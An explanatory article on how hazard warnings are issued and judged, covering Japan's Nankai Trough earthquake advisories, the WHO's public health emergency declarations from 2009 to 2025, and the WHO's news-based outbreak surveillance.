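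The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011 came as a surprise, although a magnitude 7.3 earthquake had struck the same area two days earlier. In 2017 a government working group concluded that no established method could predict the time, place or size of an earthquake with high certainty. *Study on the Basic Framework of the Operation of the Nankai Trough* (Ohtani and Tanihara, 2023) describes what followed as a move from "deterministic" prediction to "uncertain" information. The present system began in May 2019.

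The Nankai Trough runs for about 800 kilometres from Suruga Bay to the island of Kyushu, and has produced a great earthquake about every 100 to 150 years. Some came in pairs, about 30 hours apart in 1854 and two years apart in the 1940s. According to *Damage Projections for Nankai Trough and Greater Tokyo Earthquakes*, the government's worst case is 298,000 deaths, more than 200,000 of them from the tsunami. If most people evacuated early, tsunami deaths would fall to about 90,000.

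### How an assessment works

The JMA watches the zone where it expects the great earthquake to start, plus a strip about 50 kilometres wide beyond the trough. It begins an assessment when its quick estimate puts an earthquake there at magnitude 6.8 or more, or when instruments detect unusual slow slip, in which the plates slide past each other without shaking. Within 5 to 30 minutes it announces that it is investigating. It then convenes a panel of academic experts, to whom staff from the agencies that run the instruments present their data. Naoshi Hirata, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. The result comes two hours after the earthquake at the earliest, in one of three forms:

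| Bulletin | Condition | What the government asks | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megathrust Earthquake Alert | Magnitude 8.0 or more on the plate boundary | People who could not outrun a tsunami leave in advance; others prepare and carry on | One week, then a week at the lower level |
| Megathrust Earthquake Attention | Magnitude 7.0 or more in the watched area, or unusual slow slip | Check supplies and escape routes, be ready to flee at once, carry on with normal life | One week; after slow slip, about as long again as the slip lasted |
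| Investigation completed | Neither of the above | Ordinary preparedness | – |

The panel bases these decisions on moment magnitude, which measures the slip on the fault and takes longer to calculate than the quick estimate.

Fukuwa explains that the designers chose the one-week limit because a longer evacuation would strain evacuees and society, not for seismological reasons. The JMA never issues an all-clear. When the week ends, the government stops asking for special precautions.

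### The first use, in August 2024

At 16:42 on 8 August 2024 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck off Miyazaki, at the southwestern edge of the watched area. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) issued its ordinary warnings of strong shaking 14 seconds after the earthquake began and of a tsunami about a minute later. It announced an investigation at 17:00, and the panel met at 17:30. The panel had to decide whether the moment magnitude had reached 7.0, and estimates from several institutions were close to that threshold. It settled on exactly 7.0, and at 19:15 the JMA issued the lower-level bulletin, the first since the system began. The JMA's press release, *南海トラフ地震臨時情報（巨大地震注意）について* (2024), stated that a great earthquake was now more likely than usual, but not certain to come within any particular period.

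The evidence that a great earthquake was "more likely" came from a worldwide count of past earthquakes. Of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7.0 or more between 1904 and 2014, six (0.4%, or one in 240) were followed within a week by an earthquake of at least magnitude 7.8 within 50 kilometres. The official estimate for the Nankai Trough was then a 70–80% chance of a great earthquake within 30 years, or 0.08–0.10% a week if the risk is constant. The advisory therefore meant the risk was four or five times normal. For the upper level, the same kind of count gives 7 cases in 103, or about 7%, which Hirata puts at roughly 100 times normal.

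The JMA reported on the fault every day for a week and saw nothing out of the ordinary. At 17:00 on 15 August the government ended its call for special precautions and told people to keep up their everyday ones, because a great earthquake remained possible. On 6 September the JMA said that the likelihood had risen after the earthquake and had since declined with time. Nobody in charge called the advisory a false alarm or a mistake. This was consistent with what they had said at the start, but it means that a single quiet week could not have counted against them. Checking a claimed chance of one in 240 would take hundreds of advisories.

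### What people understood and did

Most residents had never heard of the system. The pandemic began just as the government was about to publicise it, and Fukuwa says three years were lost. In the Seismological Society of Japan's collection, Toshitaka Baba, a tsunami researcher at Tokushima University, reports on a Tokushima Prefecture survey with 2,963 replies. Only 24% of respondents had known of the bulletins beforehand, and 55% first learned of them from this one. After it, 37% thought a large earthquake was going to happen. Some complained that they did not know what they were supposed to do.

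Researchers disagree about how many people took the recommended steps. Takeda, a JMA official, cites two surveys by the disaster researcher Naoya Sekiya, who found that hardly anyone secured furniture, checked evacuation routes or stocked up. Hirata cites a study by Yasumoto and colleagues in which many people checked their shelters and routes, particularly those who were already well prepared. These accounts could both be right if the advisory reminded people who were already careful to check their preparations, while others worried without acting.

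Many people also did things the government had not asked for. The Independent reports panic buying of emergency food, cancelled events and closed businesses. Ishibashi lists beach closures, mass cancellations at tourist resorts, and trains that slowed or did not run. It was the middle of the summer holiday season, and many people changed or cancelled trips to the coast. Since national guidance told residents to carry on with normal life, much of this disruption came from the decisions of travellers, companies and local authorities.

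Local authorities had little guidance, because the 2019 guidelines dealt mainly with the upper alert level. Asia News Network's *Japanese government to revise Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* reports that areas differed on whether to open evacuation centres or cancel planned events. Tokushima upgraded its liaison office to a full disaster headquarters in under three hours. Hirata thinks the national message may have been too weak, because officials worried more about panic than about indifference.

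The most troubling results come from homes for the elderly. Kanai and colleagues wrote to 420 homes in tsunami zones and received 96 replies, which Baba summarises. Seven homes had wanted to evacuate their residents but could not, four had moved them to a higher floor, and none had moved them to higher ground. This did no harm in August 2024, because the advisory was at the lower level, which does not call for evacuation. But 64 of the 96 said they would not or could not evacuate in advance even at the upper level, mostly because residents were too frail to move or had nowhere to receive care. Advance evacuation is the main measure the upper level adds, and these residents are among the people who need it most. The advisory did prompt 41 of the homes to revise their disaster plans.

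The Cabinet Office, which coordinates disaster policy, reviewed the episode in December 2024 and revised its guidelines in 2025 to specify what companies and residents should do at each level. It now holds a joint press conference with the JMA as soon as a bulletin comes out and warns against hoarding and false rumours. It left the criteria and the names of the levels for longer-term study.

On 13 January 2025, an earthquake initially estimated at magnitude 6.9 struck near the site of the August one. Its moment magnitude was 6.7. The JMA announced an investigation at 21:55, according to The Japan News' *Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information Issued After Major Quake in Miyazaki Pref* (2025), and closed it at 23:45 after finding that the risk had not increased.

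### The northern advisories

In December 2022, the government set up a separate system for the Pacific coast of northern Japan, drawing on lessons from the 2011 earthquake. The system has only one level of advisory, which an earthquake of about magnitude 7 or more can trigger. The stated chance of a great earthquake in the following week then rises from 0.1% to 1%.

The JMA first issued this advisory after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori at 23:15 on 8 December 2025. It was released at 02:00 the next morning and covered 182 municipalities. Officials asked residents to sleep in their day clothes, with helmets, shoes and emergency bags by the bed, as Newsday (2025) reports. This asked more of people than checking emergency supplies, though they could still go to work. Four days later another earthquake sent a small tsunami ashore. The JMA declined to extend the advisory because this was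 not the magnitude 8 earthquake it had warned of, according to Adnkronos' *Tsunami Advisories Issued Briefly for Northern Japan* (2025). The advisory ended on schedule after a week, with a reminder to stay prepared, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends* (2025).

On 20 April 2026 a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off the same coast led to a second advisory. Associated Press' *Earthquake sets off brief tsunami alert and a megaquake advisory* (2026) describes the same area, probabilities and advice to continue daily life. That week also passed without a great earthquake. If the stated chances of 0.4%, 1% and 1% are right, there was a 98% chance that no great earthquake would follow any of the three advisories. The record so far is therefore what one would expect if those chances are right, but also if the advisories have no predictive value.

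### Is the probability good enough to act on?

The most thorough critic is Ishibashi, whose hypothesis started the old prediction programme. In the Seismological Society of Japan's collection, he argues for abolishing the Nankai advisories. He points out that the six great earthquakes in the worldwide count, including a pair off Vanuatu in 2009, happened in places with their own geology, and nobody has shown that the Nankai Trough behaves like them. Earthquakes of about magnitude 7 are common off Miyazaki, and none since at least the seventeenth century has preceded a great Nankai earthquake. He also sees no physical reason why a magnitude 7.0 earthquake should raise the risk and a 6.7 should not.

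The day after the August earthquake, Jiji Press' *「地震への備え、再確認を」 15日まで毎日状況説明* (2024) quoted Hirata as saying that it was one of a recurring series and that no data suggested a change in the locking between the plates. A seabed study covered in South China Morning Post's *Japan’s deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* (2026) found the locked zone far more changeable than scientists had believed.

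For the upper level, Ishibashi thinks the official 7% chance of a second earthquake within a week may be much too low. He counts three occasions on which the trough broke in two stages, and in two of them (67%) the second stage followed within about two days. He admits that three cases are too few for the number to mean much. His stronger objection is practical. After a magnitude 8 earthquake, tsunami warnings would have people fleeing within minutes, while the alert would take two hours or more, and the second earthquake might come before the alert. He would use the first earthquake itself as the signal to act.

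Hirata agrees that residents would already be on the move before his panel reached a conclusion. He defends the lower level by arguing that a rise in risk after a large earthquake is a statistical fact, even if the chance remains small by everyday standards. He says its purpose is to prepare people to leave promptly when a tsunami warning comes, knowing where they will go, by which route, with what and with whom. Fukuwa adds that people cannot stay vigilant all the time and need an occasional prompt. Ishibashi replies that anyone who values the bulletin mainly because it frightens people into drills is using science as a pretext. He would prefer a national earthquake preparedness week, since most of Japan is at risk all the time and a Nankai earthquake may well come without an advisory.

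On the lower level Hirata has the better argument, because precautions that take so little effort don't need a precise probability. Suppose an advisory saved about 11,000 lives in the worst case, a tenth of what early evacuation could save. At a 0.4% chance of that earthquake, the average is 44 lives per advisory, or 11 if the worldwide count overstates the risk fourfold. The tenth is a guess, and most great earthquakes would fall short of the worst case, but spending a few minutes checking an evacuation route would be worthwhile under a wide range of assumptions. The same reasoning gives much less support to closing a beach for a week, and moving frail people out of a nursing home can itself harm them. Those decisions depend heavily on whether the chance is 0.1%, 1% or 7%.

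The fixed end date limits the cost of precautions and spares officials from declaring the danger over, which they could not honestly do. But the risk fades gradually, while the official advice stops at a set hour. This mismatch could be serious after an upper-level alert, because in Ishibashi's view half of the trough would not yet have ruptured, and precautions such as slower trains might make sense for months or even years.

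It is less clear whether announcing the likely outcome in advance protects the JMA's credibility. The Cabinet Office of Japan now teaches the point in an online course, which includes a quiz question on whether scientists can predict earthquakes. Baba, however, worries that people will stop acting once they learn how rarely a great earthquake follows an advisory. Fukuwa thought the public reacted fairly calmly in January and December 2025, which could mean that people understood the advisories better or that they had begun to ignore them. Surveys after each advisory could help distinguish the two by asking people whether they had checked their escape route.

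## The World Health Organization's emergency declarations, 2009 to 2025

The World Health Organization's main alarm, the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), has no numerical trigger, unlike Japan's earthquake advisories, which follow preset magnitudes and end after a fixed time. Until September 2025, the alarm also had only one level. The WHO's Director-General declared eight PHEICs between 2009 and 2025. Critics called the first an overreaction and said several of the others came too late. Official reviews largely rejected the charge of overreaction, but they agreed that the declaration for the 2014 Ebola epidemic was late.

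### How the alarm works

The International Health Regulations (IHR), which now have 197 member states, set the rules for emergency declarations. The WHO's members rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, to cover any event that could spread disease across borders instead of a fixed list of diseases. A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no threshold for cases, deaths or probability.

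The process normally starts in the country where the event occurs. Officials there ask four questions: whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread abroad, and whether it could well lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A government that expects trade restrictions has both a legal reason to report and a strong economic reason not to. The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, but it must first ask the government concerned to verify them. It generally may not pass a government's notification on to other countries until the Director-General declares an emergency or there are other grounds, such as confirmed spread abroad.

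The Director-General then convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, which should include at least one nominated by the affected country. The country can present its views but cannot ask for a postponement. The committee only advises the Director-General, who makes the decision. The Director-General must consider the risk of interference with international traffic, among other things, so weighing the effects on trade before declaring an emergency is, to some extent, consistent with the rules.

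A declaration obliges states to do very little. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers, but these are non-binding and lapse after three months unless renewed. Governments may go further than the WHO recommends if they have scientific grounds. If they refuse entry to travellers or goods, or delay them for more than a day, they must give the WHO their reasons. The WHO can ask them to reconsider but cannot punish them if they decline. Alizamir, De Véricourt and Wang observe in *COVID-19* (2020), an interview about their research on warnings, that credibility may be the only resource the WHO has for getting others to act.

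| Declared | Event | Reported by then | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | H1N1 influenza | A few dozen confirmed cases | August 2010 |
| 5 May 2014 | International spread of polio | 68 cases that year | Still in force at the end of 2025 |
| 8 August 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | About 1,700 cases, over 900 deaths | March 2016 |
| 1 February 2016 | Birth defects linked to the Zika virus | Clusters in Brazil and French Polynesia | November 2016 |
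| 17 July 2019 | Ebola in eastern Congo | About 2,500 cases, nearly 1,700 deaths | June 2020 |
| 30 January 2020 | COVID-19 | About 7,800 cases, 170 deaths | May 2023 |
| 23 July 2022 | Mpox | Over 16,000 cases in 75 countries, 5 deaths | May 2023 |
| 14 August 2024 | Mpox, new variant | Over 15,600 cases and 537 deaths in Congo that year | September 2025 |

The number of cases at the time of declaration has ranged from a few dozen to more than 16,000. Some of that variation is reasonable, since a new influenza virus can spread much faster than Ebola, but it also means that governments cannot predict from past practice when the WHO will declare the next emergency.

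### H1N1 influenza, 2009

The first laboratory-confirmed cases of the new influenza virus appeared in Mexico in February and March 2009, according to Harvey Fineberg's *Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2014). Fineberg chaired the official review of the episode. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency on 25 April. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported more than 26,000 confirmed cases. Two days later, Chan announced phase 6, a full pandemic, on a separate WHO scale for influenza.

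The early evidence was alarming. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died, which is about 3% of everyone admitted. Health officials had also spent years preparing for H5N1 bird flu, which kills more than half of people known to have caught it. But the pandemic was mild for most people. Fineberg cites two estimates of deaths worldwide, 123,000 to 203,000 and 105,700 to 395,600, which are similar to the toll of a relatively mild year of seasonal influenza. More of the dead were children and young adults, however, so more years of life were lost than usual.

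A year later, governments were trying to get out of vaccine contracts, and billions of dollars' worth of antiviral drugs lay unused in warehouses. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) reported that the scientist who wrote the WHO's 2004 guidance on antivirals was being paid at the time by Roche, which makes one of the drugs. The guidance said that countries considering antivirals would need to stockpile them. The WHO had not published its advisers' interests and kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret. In May 2009, it had also removed the phrase "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its description of a pandemic. *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2010) accused the WHO of vastly overestimating the danger and warned that a loss of confidence could be disastrous in a worse pandemic.

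Fineberg's committee reported in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011) that it had found no evidence that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions or tried to. It concluded that the WHO had waited to declare phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, although some critics thought Chan had rushed the declaration because it triggered some countries' advance contracts for vaccines. The committee also argued that critics should judge the decision by what people knew at the time. In August 2009, long after countries needed to order vaccine, US presidential advisers still described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint of that range was about five times the eventual estimate of American deaths.

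The critics were right about the secrecy, though. Five committee members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, which the WHO published only after the pandemic was over. The WHO review found nothing corrupt in this, but it concluded that the secrecy and the unexplained change of wording had increased suspicion. The WHO's own Director-General had proposed the review, so its findings were unlikely to satisfy everyone, but the review had full access to internal documents and took testimony in front of the press.

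It is also hard to call the declaration a false alarm, because the WHO warned of a pandemic and one came. The dispute was about severity, which the influenza scale did not measure. Fineberg's table lists only three different sets of main actions for the scale's six phases. Phases 1 to 3 called for the same preparations, and phase 6 added no actions to those for phase 5. Moving from phase 5 to phase 6 therefore changed little for health ministries, but it could be worth a great deal to vaccine manufacturers.

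### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

The next major dispute was over an Ebola warning that came too late. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity working in the outbreak area, raised the alarm in March 2014, but Chan did not declare an emergency until 8 August. Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015) reports more than 26,000 cases and 11,000 deaths by May 2015.

Internal emails show that senior staff had discussed declaring an emergency two months earlier. On 5 June 2014, Sylvie Briand, who ran the WHO's department for epidemic diseases, told a colleague that a declaration was "a last resort" and that other diplomatic means might work better, according to Global News' *Emails*. BuzzFeed News' *WHO* quotes a memo sent to Chan later that month, which warned that a declaration "could be seen as a hostile act". The documents mention Guinea's mining industry and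 the risk that Saudi Arabia would bar Guinean pilgrims from Mecca. They also allege that Guinea's health ministry was hiding suspected and probable cases to reassure mine workers. The WHO denied that politics had affected the decision, according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*. The emails make it hard to believe that officials were waiting only for better medical evidence, though they don't prove that politics affected the decision.

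The official review, by the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration and a lack of independent and courageous decision-making in the early months. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) objected that the panel had focused too much on the declaration. Convening the Emergency Committee is itself a signal to other governments, though a milder one than a declaration. Chan had convened it nine times about MERS, a respiratory disease, without declaring an emergency, but she did not convene it about Ebola until August.

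It is less clear how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved. Ashish Jha of the Harvard Global Health Institute, a member of a separate expert panel, called the harm from the delay enormous in The Week's *Ebola crisis*. But the WHO had no core funds for emergencies, and according to the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, political and financial support came only after highly visible action in September, a month after the declaration. A declaration in June would have helped only to the extent that governments responded to it.

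### Ebola in eastern Congo, 2018–19

Congo announced a new Ebola outbreak in its eastern provinces on 1 August 2018. In October, when there were just over 200 cases, the Emergency Committee advised against declaring an emergency. It gave the same advice in April 2019, when there were about 1,200 cases. By its third meeting, on 14 June, there were more than 2,000 cases, and a five-year-old boy and his grandmother had died of the disease in Uganda.

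The committee declined again. According to Global Times, it called the outbreak an emergency for Congo and the region but concluded that it did not meet all the criteria for an international one. It described the cases in Uganda as "not unexpected" and praised Uganda's quick response. The committee's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the legal definition, which requires only a risk of international spread, because the disease had already crossed a border. The acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, gave a more practical reason at the time, saying that a declaration would bring little benefit and might do considerable harm because other countries might close their borders to Congo.

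On 17 July 2019, three days after laboratory tests confirmed a case in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border, the committee changed its advice. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan, declared an emergency and asked countries not to restrict travel or trade. The outbreak eventually killed about 2,300 people. Unlike in 2014, the WHO already had hundreds of staff in the area and had been warning publicly of the danger for months, so the late declaration probably mattered less.

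### COVID-19 and mpox

The committee met about the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, when there were fewer than 600 confirmed cases. Its members were divided, and Tedros did not declare an emergency. The members complained that they could only say yes or no, and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. A week later, after Tedros had visited Beijing, the committee met again and he declared an emergency. By then China had more than 7,700 confirmed cases, and 18 other countries had 82 between them.

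Alizamir and colleagues link the WHO's hesitation to its reliance on China for information. Even as Tedros declared the emergency, he praised China for "setting a new standard for outbreak response" and advised other countries against travel restrictions. On 28 February, the WHO raised its global risk assessment from "high" to "very high". Alizamir and colleagues doubt that the public could tell the difference.

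An independent panel that the WHO set up at its members' request concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It was more critical of governments, and called February a lost month because most of them waited to see what would happen. If cases double every five days, an eight-day delay triples an epidemic, and another 30 days multiplies it by 64. Many countries acted decisively only after 11 March, when Tedros described the situation as a pandemic, even though that word, unlike the emergency declared on 30 January, had no legal force under the IHR at the time.

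In June 2022 the committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, although about 3,000 people in 47 countries had caught it. In July the committee could not agree, with nine members against and six in favour. Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's backing. Several opponents thought the disease was too mild and too concentrated among men who have sex with men to justify an emergency, and worried about stigma. Weekly cases began falling in August, but this doesn't show that the declaration worked. It also doesn't show that the opponents were right, since many men had changed their behaviour or received vaccine.

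The second mpox emergency was much less controversial. In 2024 a new variant spread from Congo to four neighbouring countries that had not reported the disease before. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention declared a continental emergency on 13 August, and Tedros declared an international one a day later on the unanimous advice of his committee.

### Why governments report late

Governments have good reason to fear that reporting an outbreak will lead other countries to impose travel bans and other restrictions. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found that in 2014 nearly a quarter of the WHO's members violated the IHR by imposing travel bans or other measures beyond those the WHO recommended, with serious economic consequences for the affected countries. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days dozens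 of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. The WHO review described the lack of enforceable sanctions against such bans as the most important structural flaw in the rules.

The cost–loss rule from the first section shows how this raises a government's threshold for reporting. Suppose reporting a cluster of cases early costs a country 5 in lost trade and tourism, whether or not the cluster proves dangerous, and averts a loss of 100 if it does. Counting every country's losses, the government should report once the probability of danger reaches 5%. But if three quarters of the averted loss would have fallen on other countries, reporting saves its own country only 25, and the government's threshold rises to 20%.

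The Ebola panel proposed looking at insurance to pay countries that report outbreaks. In this example, insurance covering four fifths of the lost trade would reduce the country's cost to 1 and its threshold to 4%. The panel also wanted measures to deter other states from imposing excessive restrictions, which would make the insurance cheaper. Neither approach would help a country that fails to notice an outbreak, which is also common. By November 2014, only 64 states had told the WHO that they had the surveillance and response capacities the IHR require.

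The same fears make the declaration political. While there was only one level of emergency, the Director-General could not tell the world to take an outbreak seriously without applying the label that governments associated with closed borders. The affected country therefore had strong reason to resist a declaration, and the WHO needed that country's cooperation to learn what was happening.

### A model of reputation

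*Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a 2020 paper by Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, offers another explanation of why the WHO might warn too late, and also of why it might warn too readily. In the paper's model, an agency privately receives early information about a series of threats. For each threat, it decides what to tell a stakeholder, such as a government, that lacks this information and must choose whether to take precautions. The agency's reputation is the stakeholder's belief about how accurate the agency's information is. What the agency says about one threat affects both how the stakeholder responds to it and how much the stakeholder will believe the agency next time.

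An example with invented numbers shows how a reputation changes. Suppose a good agency's warnings come true 90% of the time and a poor agency's 50%, and a government thinks the WHO is equally likely to be either. The government then gives a warning a 70% chance of coming true. After one false alarm, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) lowers the chance that the WHO is a good agency from 50% to 17%, and the chance that its next warning will come true falls to 57%. If the government acts only when that chance is at least 60%, it will ignore the warning. The WHO would need three true warnings in a row to recover its original reputation.

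In the paper, the agency chooses its warning policy knowing that the stakeholder understands the policy and reasons in this way. This makes it a game of "Bayesian persuasion", in which the agency cannot simply lie but can decide how much its messages reveal. The solution depends on its reputation:

| Reputation | What the agency does | How this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Downplays the threat | Downplays it more as its reputation improves |
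| Moderate | Discloses everything it knows | – |
| High | Sometimes exaggerates the threat | Exaggerates it more as its reputation declines |

Few will follow a warning from an agency with a poor reputation, so the agency gains more by avoiding another false alarm than by issuing the warning. An agency with a high reputation can expect a response and can better withstand being wrong. Surprisingly, the distortion is greatest near the moderate range of reputation, so a discredited agency that is recovering its reputation becomes less candid before it becomes fully honest.

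Alizamir and colleagues apply this model to the WHO, whose reputation suffered first from its supposed exaggeration of H1N1 in 2009 and then from its late alarm over Ebola in 2014. At first sight the model fits, because the WHO was in good standing when it warned loudly about H1N1 and had lost credibility by the time it played down Ebola. In ESMT Berlin's *Death defying decisions*, de Véricourt compares the WHO with MSF, which had almost the same expertise and data in March 2014 but reached the opposite conclusion about how serious the outbreak was.

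That comparison is also evidence against the model, which assumes that the agency knows something its audience doesn't. MSF had warned about Ebola in public, and in Guinea in 2014 and China in 2020, the government had information that the WHO needed. The model's results still hold when the agency's information is imperfect, when disasters come without notice and when audiences respond differently. But none of these extensions includes a government that can withhold information from the agency, which seems to have been the WHO's main difficulty.

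The model's definition of reputation is also too narrow for 2009 because it leaves out motives. Critics accused the WHO of serving the drug industry. An agency with excellent information can still lose trust if it hides its advisers' names. Publishing those names was one of the most obvious remedies for what went wrong, yet it would not improve the agency's reputation as the model defines it.

The decisions themselves give mixed support. Chan declared the polio emergency in May 2014, when the WHO's standing should still have been low after H1N1, and only weeks before her staff advised against declaring one for Ebola. Concern about reputation cannot easily explain both decisions, whereas fear of offending the affected governments at least explains the second. The three refusals to declare an emergency over Congo only resemble downplaying, because the committee publicly expressed deep concern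 each time and hid nothing about the number of cases. For H1N1, the best candidate for exaggeration is the WHO's estimate that two billion people were likely to catch the virus. The risk researcher Gerd Gigerenzer told Cohen and Carter that the WHO stood by the figure even after a mild winter in Australia and New Zealand.

The evidence is stronger that fear for one's reputation discourages warnings in general. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources if nothing happened. This supports the half of the model in which agencies downplay threats. Testing the whole model would require measuring how much governments trusted the WHO before each decision. Without that measure,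 one can explain any late alarm by a low reputation and any early one by a high reputation.

### More levels and the amended rules

Reviewers have repeatedly proposed an intermediate level of alert to make the decision to declare an emergency less drastic. The Ebola panel suggested one in 2015, and the WHO passed the idea to a review committee, which recommended an "International Public Health Alert" in 2016. After COVID-19, another committee proposed a "World Alert and Response Notice". Either would have graded the warnings, so that weak evidence could prompt inexpensive steps such as checking hospital supplies and sending investigators.

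There are two serious objections to a lower alert level. Other countries might respond to it with the same travel bans, and the affected government would then resist it just as hard. A Director-General under pressure might also choose it when the situation called for the higher level. The influenza phases are a further caution, because extra levels are useful only if people are told to do something different at each one. These are reasons to design the levels carefully, with published criteria and a separate response for each, rather than to keep a single alarm that officials in 2014 regarded as a last resort.

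When governments amended the IHR in June 2024, they rejected a proposed "early action alert" and instead added a level above the PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General has been able to declare one since the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely in several states, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing each of these. It must also require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action. The high-risk provision allows the Director-General to act before hospitals are full.

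The new level gives the word "pandemic" a legal meaning, which it lacked in March 2020, but it does not provide the lower level of alert that officials needed in 2014. Its consequences are also unclear. Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, expect that a declaration may trigger substantial obligations under a future pandemic agreement, such as sharing virus samples and the benefits from them. Those obligations might make a declaration more effective, but they would also give governments and companies a stake in its timing, as the vaccine contracts did in 2009.

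Some of the other changes are more clearly useful. The Director-General must now give governments the Emergency Committee's membership, its views and the evidence for any recommendations. A new committee of all member states will help countries carry out the rules, but it cannot punish those that hide outbreaks or impose unjustified bans. Eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, have rejected the amendments, seven of them because their parliaments must approve the changes first. The legal effect of the new alert level on these states is therefore uncertain. The amended rules had been in force for only eight months when the WHO made its next declaration, over an Ebola epidemic, in May 2026.

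## Scanning news and rumours for outbreaks

Governments have reasons to keep quiet about outbreaks, and sometimes they do not know about them. The WHO therefore also looks for outbreaks in news stories, social media posts and informal messages, a practice called event-based surveillance. Routine surveillance, which counts cases of listed diseases on standard forms, can miss an outbreak that builds slowly or stays below a preset level, as Jean Louis, Nichols and colleagues point out in *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework*. A local newspaper may report a dozen strange deaths before any laboratory has identified the disease. It may also report a baseless rumour, so most of the work is discarding reports.

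### From a news story to a public report

*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) explains the WHO's procedure with an invented outbreak. Most reports reach the WHO through Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a platform that collects news, social media posts, government web pages and expert blogs. Language-processing software sorts this material so that analysts can search it. In the example, an analyst in Geneva finds an article about unexpected deaths among people with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea in a northern province.

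The analyst suspects cholera, compares the article with other reports and past outbreaks, and consults the WHO's cholera specialists. The analyst can then discard the report, watch it for up to a week or two, or treat it as a genuine signal. Cholera is unusual in that province and the share of patients dying is high, so the analyst asks the WHO's country office to check the report.

The country office confirms the story with the health ministry the next day, and the signal becomes an "event". In harder cases, the WHO sends a formal request to the national focal point, an office that each government must keep reachable at all hours. The WHO also has staff in about 150 countries and territories, and can check a signal through them or other local contacts while it waits for the government's answer. *Embedding public health intelligence into the global public health architecture* (Saad Duque,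 Greene-Cramer and colleagues, 2024) names verification as one of the steps that limit the speed of the whole process, especially in remote areas and war zones.

WHO staff then assess the risk of every event. If the cause is unknown or the disease could spread fast, they carry out a longer assessment, which takes two or three days in the invented case. They tell governments first, on a closed website, and may later publish a Disease Outbreak News report for the public. According to Saad Duque and colleagues, the WHO recorded 365 events in 2023 and published 68 of these reports, so the reports covered fewer than one event in five, even if each covered a different event.

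### How much the sorting removes

A presentation by the WHO's Fitzner (2025), *Data for Global Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence*, gives typical monthly counts:

| Stage | Number per month | Share that reaches the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of information retrieved | 9 million | 0.7% |
| Signals scanned | 60,000 | 1.7% |
| Relevant signals | about 1,000 | 4% |
| Events highlighted | 40 | 88% |
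| New events verified | 35 | – |

Since June 2026, WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) has printed weekly counts as well:

| Week in 2026 | Raw signals screened | Selected for detailed assessment | Escalated | New events verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–21 June | 666,000 | 36 | 23 | 4 |
| 29 June–5 July | 672,000 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| 10–16 August | 627,661 | 20 | 14 | 2 |

Over these three weeks, the WHO verified one new event for roughly every 246,000 raw signals. Fitzner's figures give a similar rate of one for every 257,000 pieces of information. But the WHO uses the word "signal" loosely. For 2024 it reported 1.2 million signals and 494 verified threats, or one threat for every 2,400 signals, evidently because it started counting at a later stage of screening.

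None of these ratios is a false alarm ratio, because nobody receives a warning about the reports that software or an analyst discards. The last step in Fitzner's table comes closest. Five of the 40 highlighted events, about 12%, remained unverified, and some of those may have been real outbreaks. The whole process is the two-stage screening described in the first section on a very large scale, with checks that take little work first and more demanding ones at the end.

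The WHO does not publish a count of the outbreaks it misses. The tables do not include outbreaks that the software filtered out or that no journalist wrote about.

### ProMED and unconfirmed reports

The Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, or ProMED, publishes on far less evidence than the WHO. It began in 1994 as an email list with 40 subscribers and had more than 20,000 in over 160 countries by 2001, according to two of its moderators (Woodall and Calisher, 2001, *ProMED-mail*). The moderators, who are specialists in human, animal and plant disease, select reports, add comments and post them. They label reports they cannot confirm as requests for information.

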